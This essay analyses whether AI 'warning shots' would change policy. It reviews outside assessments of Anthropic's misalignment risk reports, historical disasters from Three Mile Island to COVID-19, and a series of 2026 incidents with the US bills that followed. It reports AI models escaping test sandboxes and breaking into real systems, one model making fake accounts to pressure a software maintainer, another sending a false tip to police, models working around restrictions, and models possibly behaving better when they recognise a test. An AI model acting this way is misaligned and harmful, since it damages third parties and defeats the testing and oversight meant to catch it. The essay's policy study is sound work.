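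METR reviewed that assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

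If they are right, outsiders can learn little from a test result unless it is alarming. The main reason to think the risk is low will also weaken with each more capable model. A government that waits for Anthropic's tests to show a high risk could wait too long, because the tests might show a low risk even if the risk is high.

One difficulty is that models may behave well because they recognise a test. METR (2026) had already raised this problem in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after the British tests, Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Better training would be good news, but Bostrom's argument predicts that models will behave better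 when they know they are being tested.

Explicit thresholds do not remove the ambiguity. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Although METR had extensive private access and Anthropic's cooperation, its judgement was uncertain and came almost four months after that date, nearly long enough for AI's time horizon to double.

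Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is too immature for anyone to verify companies' safety claims. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that models learned to do well on those benchmarks. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that rival companies and independent scientists can judge it. Publication would also make test results work somewhat like a fire alarm, because every company and government would know that the others had seen the same evidence.

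### Evidence that would favour each side

Christiano's expectation of frequent and visible failures will look right if failures become more serious roughly in step with models' abilities and keep appearing outside tests. The evidence would favour Bostrom's view if failures become rarer in tests but not in ordinary use, or if models behave well only when they recognise a test. A jump of several doublings in a single model would also favour his view, because it would shorten the period in which failures are frightening but survivable. A long stretch without failures would favour neither view, because a safe model and a patient, deceptive one would both produce it.

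Researchers could learn more by having one team train some models to have hidden aims, mix them with ordinary models, and ask a second team to find them. If the second team kept succeeding as models became more capable, a treacherous turn would be less of a worry. If its success rate fell with each generation, governments would have measurable evidence that good behaviour in tests was becoming a less reliable sign of safety.

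Whether politicians would recognise a warning is easier to study. Researchers could ask several hundred legislators and officials now which events would lead them to support particular restrictions on AI, and ask them again after one of those events happened. If most stood by their answers, it would be reasonable to expect warning shots to change policy. If most found reasons why the event did not count, Gwern's pessimism would be justified, and governments would have a strong reason to make their triggers automatic.

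## What past disasters did to policy

Until someone surveys legislators in that way, the best evidence on how politicians respond to warnings comes from earlier disasters. Governments signed two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl accident, but took more than five years to agree on one after COVID-19, which killed far more people. Much of the difference comes from what experts and officials had prepared beforehand.

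### Kingdon's three streams

Most research on this question starts from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the issues competing for politicians' attention. The policy stream contains solutions, which civil servants, academics and lobbyists often develop for years without a particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and the views of whoever holds office.

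Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Somebody usually has to bring them together, and Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes them as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in changing the agenda. They typically have a proposal already and are looking for a problem to attach it to.

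Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that a solution may have to exist before a problem becomes urgent, because government attention often jumps to a different problem before anyone has considered the options from scratch. They add that most windows of opportunity for policy change close before anyone uses them.

Kingdon's framework is easier to apply to the past than to the future. After a reform, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a solution and a favourable mood, and researchers have often used Kingdon's terms loosely. But the framework's claim that a shock without a ready solution will seldom lead to major change can be tested against the historical record.

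### Focusing events

Kingdon thought that statistics alone often fail to get a problem noticed, and that the problem then needs what he called a focusing event. He used the term for disasters, powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, who compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in his 1997 book *After Disaster*, narrowed the definition to sudden, fairly rare events that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. The event must also harm a particular place or group, or suggest that such harm is possible, so a near miss can qualify. Birkland speaks only of "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

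*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference paper, argues that such events often obscure what went wrong, though Birkland had originally expected them to clarify it. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, people variously blamed guns, video games, music, careless parents and a lack of money for school programmes. Congress responded with harsher penalties and more funding for school security, largely because it had the power to do both. A legislature's existing powers can thus shape its response more than the causes of the event do.

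Kingdon wrote that focusing events need an "accompaniment", and Birkland agrees. An event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it does not create new politics by itself. For example, the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990.

Several events close together can have more effect than one. In Kingdon's interviews, transport experts brought up air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego the previous autumn and a crash in Chicago that spring. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. This evidence supports the suggestion, made in online debate about warning shots, that a series of smaller AI incidents might persuade sceptics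 as effectively as one large one.

### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, so the operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency water supply. Part of the reactor core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that about two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

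The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island injured nobody, but it transformed American nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, opened an operations centre staffed around the clock, required plants to report significant events immediately, and overhauled operator training. Within nine months, nuclear companies created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The NRC already had wide powers, so many of these changes did not have to wait for a new statute.

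Three Mile Island did not lead to a treaty. The radiation had not crossed a border, and the United States could correct its own rules. Other countries still learned from the accident. NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led to Sweeping and Permanent Changes* reports that France improved its control rooms and operator training, and that the accident sped up plans for voluntary safety reviews by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

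The accident also prompted the IAEA to write two sets of non-binding guidelines on emergencies, which turned out to matter more. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered help between countries. *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered warnings about radiation that might cross a border. Experts and observers from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, took part in the meetings that produced the second set. The IAEA had already sent governments model agreements on emergency assistance in 1967.

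On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The IAEA's governing board met on 21 May and asked for two international agreements. The IAEA Bulletin (1986) reports that the board wanted the drafters to take two existing sets of guidelines into account. Experts from 62 countries agreed on both texts in less than four weeks, from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

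The negotiators saved time in 1986 because they mostly had to turn existing advice into a legal duty. The 1985 guidelines recommended reporting any actual or possible release of radioactive material that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The convention on early notification uses nearly the same test. Under both documents, countries are to report the location and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather, monitoring results and planned protective measures. Each country is also to name a contact who can be reached at any hour.

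They also kept the duty narrow. Governments must warn their neighbours of an accident, but the convention does not require them to make their reactors safer. It covers only accidents that could affect another country, so it might not have covered Three Mile Island. Countries can opt out of binding settlement of disputes, and they may choose whether to report accidents outside the convention's list, such as those involving nuclear weapons. The convention needed the consent of only three countries to enter into force, which it did on 27 October 1986. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

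The Fukushima accident in Japan, which followed an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. France's president, Nicolas Sarkozy, pressed for deep reform of international nuclear safety and promised a special G20 meeting, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*. The IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

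This was partly because most of the damage was in Japan. The 1986 conventions had also already filled the obvious gap that Chernobyl exposed, the lack of any general duty to warn other countries. The natural next step in 2011 was compulsory outside inspection, which would have required every government to give up some control over its own plants. Countries also disagreed about what the accident meant. Germany decided to close all its reactors, while Britain went on planning new ones.

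### The ozone hole

Chemists warned about chlorofluorocarbons in 1974, but industry lobbying delayed action for about a decade. Diplomats still made progress during that time, and in March 1985, two months before researchers reported the ozone hole, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The convention didn't limit any chemicals, but it committed its members to cooperate and gave them a framework for negotiating limits later.

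The other streams also favored an agreement. The UN Environment Programme, under Mostafa Tolba, had the expertise and standing to run the talks. DuPont, the largest producer, began to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. In Washington, Secretary of State George Shultz helped win the support of the Reagan administration, which generally opposed regulation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after the discovery was published.

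The Montreal Protocol began with modest cuts in ozone-depleting substances and let its members tighten them as the science improved. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so that those countries could not profit by taking over production. Countries have since phased out about 98% of these substances compared with 1990 levels. The discovery of the ozone hole added urgency to a negotiation that was already under way. If researchers had discovered the hole in 1975, before there were diplomatic talks or plausible substitutes, the response would probably have been much slower.

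### COVID-19

COVID-19 did enormous harm, but in other ways it was a poor focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues point out that it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and that officials knew about it before the public did. China reported the first cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, but widespread American media coverage began only in February and March.

Congress moved very fast once it was alarmed about COVID-19. On 4 March 2020, the House of Representatives introduced a bill to spend $8.3 billion on the emergency, and it became law two days later. A $2 trillion relief law followed before the end of the month. DeLeo and colleagues counted eleven federal COVID-19 laws by the third quarter of 2020. These laws paid for testing and health care, supported businesses and relaxed the rules of existing programmes, but none was aimed at preventing another pandemic. The study ended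 during the pandemic, so it could not include later reforms. Still, it shows that a legislature can respond to a disaster within days and spend trillions of dollars without addressing the risk of another one.

International preparation took much longer. In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted one in May 2025. It is legally binding, but the WHO cannot enforce it, and the United States did not take part. How countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them was one of the hardest questions, and negotiators left it to a later annex. China and the United States also argued about where the virus came from, whereas after Chernobyl nobody could seriously doubt the source of the fallout.

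Governments had been warned by earlier outbreaks. After SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, spread in 2003, they strengthened the WHO's reporting rules in 2005 in response. After the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, experts again called for better preparation, but governments did not agree to a new binding treaty.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

These cases suggest that a disaster is more likely to lead to an international agreement when a trusted institution already exists that can bring countries together and draft a text, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments and industries have compatible interests, and a workable solution is available. The table gives a rough judgement of each case.

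| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Compatible interests | Solution ready | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Little reason to negotiate | Mainly domestic | No treaty |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a narrow duty | Yes | Two conventions in 5 months |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Limited | Partly | Partly | Non-binding plan |
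| Ozone hole | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | Yes | Binding limits in 28 months |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Binding but weak treaty after 5 years |

The list is useful for planning, but five cases are too few to establish it. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and only a few appear in the table. Chernobyl and the ozone hole met all or nearly all the conditions, so they can't show whether four would have been enough or which one mattered most. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each case ended, and may judge that interests were compatible just because governments signed something, which would make the condition a restatement of the result.

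Famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember Chernobyl and the ozone hole partly because they led to treaties, and tend to forget disasters that changed nothing. Governments also agreed on the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without waiting for a disaster in either place. Fear of a shared catastrophe can evidently lead even hostile governments to cooperate. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was a near miss that ended without a nuclear explosion, and by August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had set up an emergency hotline and, with Britain, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

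### Disasters and policy in 85 countries

A larger sample avoids some of these problems. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested whether countries improve their disaster policies after floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards. From 2007 to 2015, governments had rated their own progress on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used ratings from 85 countries and calculated:

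policy change = average rating in 2011–2015 − average rating in 2007–2011

They then took data on disasters from an international database and compared each country with its own past:

hazard score = average harm in 2007–2011 ÷ long-term average harm

A score above 1 means the country suffered more than usual. The researchers calculated separate scores for the number of disasters, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They repeated the analysis with long-term averages over 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and accounted for national income, hazard type and countries' initial ratings.

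About three quarters of the 85 countries reported some progress on policy, but the amount of progress had almost no correlation with how badly disasters had hit them, and the weak correlation was slightly negative. Japan's economic losses were 3.4 times its long-term average, mainly because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, yet its policy change score was zero. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times its average, and it reported the second-largest improvement of all the countries. Disasters may therefore have prompted reform in some places, but not reliably enough to appear in the overall pattern.

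The main weakness is that governments rated their own work. After a disaster, officials may realize that their country's plans were worse than they had believed and rate them more harshly, which could hide real reform. Japan may also have had less room to improve because it was already well prepared, although Nohrstedt and colleagues found no sign that high initial ratings explained the overall result.

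Most floods and storms are also familiar. Birkland argues that in fields where disasters happen regularly, another one adds little information. A warning shot about AI would matter because it revealed something most politicians had not believed. The study is therefore a better guide to what would happen after the tenth similar AI incident than after the first. It is still strong evidence that enough damage does not automatically lead to better policy.

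### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

A disaster can change policy without improving it. Nohrstedt and colleagues note that pressure on politicians to "do something" can lead to hasty or disproportionate measures. Many people regard American nuclear power as an example. After Three Mile Island, utilities cancelled many planned reactors, stricter safety rules raised costs, and the NRC did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. The accident killed nobody, but if fear of reactors kept coal plants running, the response may have caused many deaths, because air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

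The NRC defends its new rules on the grounds that they made reactors significantly safer. The industry also had good reason to want better-trained operators, since it still had dozens of reactors to run and a second accident might have closed them all. The inspection institute that companies founded in 1979 became the model for an international association of nuclear operators formed after Chernobyl.

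The Three Mile Island accident was also not the main cause of the nuclear industry's decline, which had begun years earlier. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that nuclear power had lost its protected position in Washington and was "for all practical purposes, dead" as an option for new plants by 1974. The accident probably sped up the decline and made it harder to reverse. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the EA Forum, treats the accident as a case in which the public successfully demanded regulation. That is fair but incomplete, because the industry had already been losing political protection for years.

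The safety rules on operator training and fault reporting were well aimed at what had gone wrong. The decline in construction reflected a general loss of enthusiasm for nuclear power that did not distinguish between badly run plants and the technology as a whole, and it may have done more harm than good.

### The Patriot Act

The USA Patriot Act is a clearer case of haste. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of September 11. The official commission on the attacks did not begin work until more than a year later and reported in 2004, so Congress chose a remedy well before anyone had thoroughly investigated the cause. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many of the Act's provisions, if not most, for years. In Kingdon's terms, they were existing solutions that became attached to a new problem.

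Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act allowed the government to demand business records for terrorism investigations. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005 but repeatedly renewed it. Intelligence agencies later used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which the public learned in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. In 2014, a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference. The following year, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

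Supporters can reasonably answer that nobody knew in October 2001 whether more attacks were coming. Someone had begun mailing anthrax to politicians and journalists within weeks of the hijackings, and waiting three years for a report would have been very risky. The Act also made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, and the commission later aimed most of its criticism at the FBI and the CIA. Birkland also thinks the many policy changes after the attacks probably brought improvements, but he doubts the debate focused on what mattered most.

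This defence justifies granting emergency powers better than keeping them. Congress could have passed a narrow one-year law and required a new vote after an investigation. The repeated renewals suggest that even an expiry date is a weak safeguard when politicians fear being blamed for an attack that comes soon after they let a power lapse.

People had worked out most of the content of the Patriot Act and the Chernobyl conventions in advance. The conventions drew on guidelines that experts from rival countries had written in 1985 for the problem that Chernobyl exposed. The Patriot Act drew on one side's existing ambitions, and a frightened Congress had little time to ask which of them would have prevented the attacks. Preparation makes a policy more likely to pass, but the result still depends on who prepared it and for what purpose.

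### How far the comparison with AI goes

Three Mile Island is the most encouraging precedent for a domestic response, because it shows that a near miss can lead to strict rules. But unusual circumstances helped. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident, and Americans had already been arguing about reactor safety for years. They knew what a meltdown would mean, which fits Elmore's view that a warning shot works mainly on people who already understand the danger. The country also had a specialised regulator that could inspect every reactor and change its rules. A government without a comparable AI regulator would first have to create one.

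The IAEA had existed for 28 years when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and the Soviet Union was already a member. AI has no equally established body that combines technical knowledge, experience in drafting treaties and the trust of rival powers. Many AI incidents are also harder to trace to a cause than radioactive fallout is.

Commercial interests make AI even harder to restrict. Chlorofluorocarbons were a small part of the chemical industry, and the companies that made them could expect to profit from the replacements. American nuclear power was already in decline by 1979. AI companies are growing very quickly, and they have no substitute product that would preserve their revenue if they stopped building frontier models. A coalition against restrictions would therefore be much stronger than it was in 1979 or 1987, unless the companies came to want restrictions.

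The danger from AI can also grow during the negotiations, whereas the world's reactors did not become more hazardous between April and September 1986. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 129 days, the recent rate METR reports, it would a little more than double in five months. It would grow about a hundredfold in 28 months, the time between the publication of the ozone discovery and the Montreal Protocol. An agreement based on the abilities that caused an incident could be out of date before governments signed it. Starting with a basic agreement and tightening it later, as the Montreal Protocol did, would suit AI better than negotiating a complete set of limits at once.

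The prepared government in the earlier invented example took seven months to put effective restrictions in place. Cold War rivals agreed on the Chernobyl conventions in five months, but these committed them only to warn and help each other. The Montreal Protocol, which did restrict an industry, took four times as long as the response in the example, even though a framework treaty already existed. Seven months is therefore optimistic for an international limit on AI development, and more realistic for a duty to report dangerous incidents.

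Governments could draft such a duty before they agree on how dangerous AI is, as the IAEA's experts did for radiation. They would need to settle which events to report, what information to include and whom to contact. The duty should probably cover more kinds of events than the nuclear convention does. A model that breaks out of a test and does no damage abroad might be the AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, and if the duty covered only harm that crosses borders, other governments would have to learn of it from the news.

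## The AI incidents of 2026 and the response in Washington

The United States in 2026 is a more direct test of the role of warning shots than any nuclear accident. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. By October, Anthropic and British government testers had described several more cases of models attacking or interfering with real systems. The incidents injured nobody, the companies admitted that their models were responsible, and members of Congress already had bills drafted. In those ways the episode resembled Three Mile Island. But no federal agency had anything like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power over reactors, so binding safety rules for AI developers mostly required a new statute, which Congress had not passed by early December.

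### Models that attacked real systems

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and the test was meant to run without internet access. In a letter to the Speaker, 19 Democratic members of the House wrote that a model had reportedly escaped through an unknown security flaw, gone undetected on the internet for days, and carried out a sophisticated attack on another company (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion in mid-July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promising stronger protections around training and testing.

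Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were working on the understanding that their environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta confirmed a similar incident in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

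The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. The institute reports that no harm resulted. When it later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Yet when the institute asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful. A regulator that only questioned the model about right and wrong would therefore have learned little about how it would act.

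On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

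These cases meet one of MIRI's criteria unusually well, because nobody could seriously dispute that AI was involved. They had much less visceral impact, since they caused no memorable disruption such as a blackout or petrol queues. They also show how slow the first of the four delays can be. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but Anthropic took months to find some of its own cases, and the public learned of most of them from the organisations that had run the tests.

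### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). A day later the post had more than 115 million views. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested. Leaving before then made it harder to accuse him of promoting Anthropic's stock.

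Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at frontier companies since 2023, including the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. One difference this time was that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, as Newport recounts in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

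Coxon's post contained no new evidence about what AI systems can do, but it seems to have prompted more action in Congress than the July breach had. Several bipartisan efforts appeared within a week. Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms would explain this fairly well. Many people had read about the breach on their own, but they could see from the post's 115 million views and a senior employee's public agreement that others were worried too. The effects of the two events are hard to separate, though, because a similar resignation in 2024, before any model had broken into a real company, might have attracted much less attention.

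### The June executive order

The Trump administration had begun to change its approach months before the breach. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced the Mythos model and its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Until then, officials had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and focused on preempting state laws.

In late May the White House was ready to issue an executive order on frontier models and had invited AI executives to the signing ceremony. President Trump postponed the order, worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed an order that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls nearly identical to the postponed one.

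Under the order, developers can let the government examine a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before its wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of the models' abilities (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Developers can also give "trusted partners" early access, so that critical infrastructure operators can fix weaknesses before attackers learn of them. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any intention to create a licensing regime (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

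The administration did use compulsion that month, through export controls. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later in June. The government could evidently stop a company from offering a model without a new law, but it had to use a tool designed for another purpose, and the effect was much broader than the written restriction.

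A demonstration of hacking ability that hurt nobody changed executive policy in about two months. It probably helped that the NSA and other security agencies already understood hacking. But the order would not have done much about the July breach even if OpenAI had followed it perfectly, because it concerns models that are nearly ready for release and the breach happened inside a company's own test.

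### What the bills would require

Two days after OpenAI identified its models as responsible, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

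Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had started work on a bill earlier. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has the same date as Trump's executive order, and they later championed it as the FRONTIER Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would mainly require developers to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model and to report accidents to CAISI, the government's AI testing body, which would also license outside auditors. In exchange, the bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

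An even earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), came from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a compulsory testing programme for the most advanced systems, covering dangers such as loss of control.

On 3 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards would cover how to check agents' actions, record them in tamper-proof logs and keep an inventory of every agent in use. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations,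 but the government would press companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

| Measure | Date | Main requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | June 2026 | Early government access to new models | None (voluntary) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Ability to shut models down; federal shutdown orders | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order |
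| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June 2026 | Safety reports, incident reports and licensed auditors | $1 million per violation in the draft |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | September 2025 | Testing by the Energy Department | At least $1 million a day |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September 2026 | Standards for organisations that use AI agents | None for most organisations |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Independent auditors; controls against unintended access | None (voluntary) |

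The penalties differ more than they appear to in the table. A company that defied a shutdown order for a month could owe $600 million, enough to matter to a large developer, while a single $1 million fine would be trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

### Whether the bills fit the incidents

Few of these measures would have prevented the breach at Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act helps only once someone knows which model to shut down, and for several days nobody did. When OpenAI found out, it shut down the unreleased model without an order. The Act would matter more if a company refused to stop its model or was unable to.

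The FRONTIER Act would have gotten the facts to a federal agency sooner, but the incidents happened before its pre-deployment safety reports would have been due. Representative Suhas Subramanyam noticed this gap. In August he called for adding containment language to the bill and for a committee vote in September, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Of the legislative proposals, his most closely matched what had gone wrong.

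Testing by the Energy Department might have revealed dangerous tendencies before a model went on sale. It would also have created more chances for a model to escape, because nearly all the 2026 break-ins happened during tests, one of which was run by a government institute. A compulsory testing programme would need its own strict isolation rules, especially since the department would test for loss of control.

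Supporters of these bills could fairly reply that legislators should respond to a warning shot by preparing for the next incident rather than the last one. The Act is meant for future systems that resist being shut down. Even so, the mismatch supports Birkland's observation that legislatures tend to respond with the proposals and powers they already have. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was ten months old when OpenAI disclosed the breach, and the senators cited the incidents as a reason to vote on it unchanged.

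### Momentum and stall in September

In August the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, and lawmakers complained that its strategy was "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Casar and colleagues demanded immediate hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. In their letter they made the warning-shot argument, calling the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and urging Congress to act before a larger catastrophe.

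Soon after Coxon's resignation, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The main negotiators were the Republicans Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader, with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not released a text, but they were building on a bill about AI innovation and accountability that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

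Within a day, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, publicly raised concerns about the talks (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). She wanted independent testing and strong federal standards, and opposed preempting state laws in return for weak federal ones. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the sponsors could not simply proceed without Democrats.

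On 14 September, Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "hoax". He found it suspicious that the leaders of an industry would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. In another post he argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The June export controls give that last claim some support.

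Speaker Mike Johnson made a calmer case. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate" and are free to slow down if they want to, but he argued that a moratorium imposed by Congress would make the United States lose its edge over China. These claims fit together poorly, because if slowing down would let China catch up, it would do so whether Congress or the companies made the decision. Johnson's position also doesn't solve the problem the companies had described in July, that none of them wants to slow down alone.

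Some Republicans disagreed with Trump. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but thought that the industry should set rules first and that Congress could then write some of them into law. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to computer networks (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

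By then the House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after the midterm elections on 3 November, and Johnson signalled that it would not act on AI before leaving. Some House Democrats asked him to keep members in Washington until they passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

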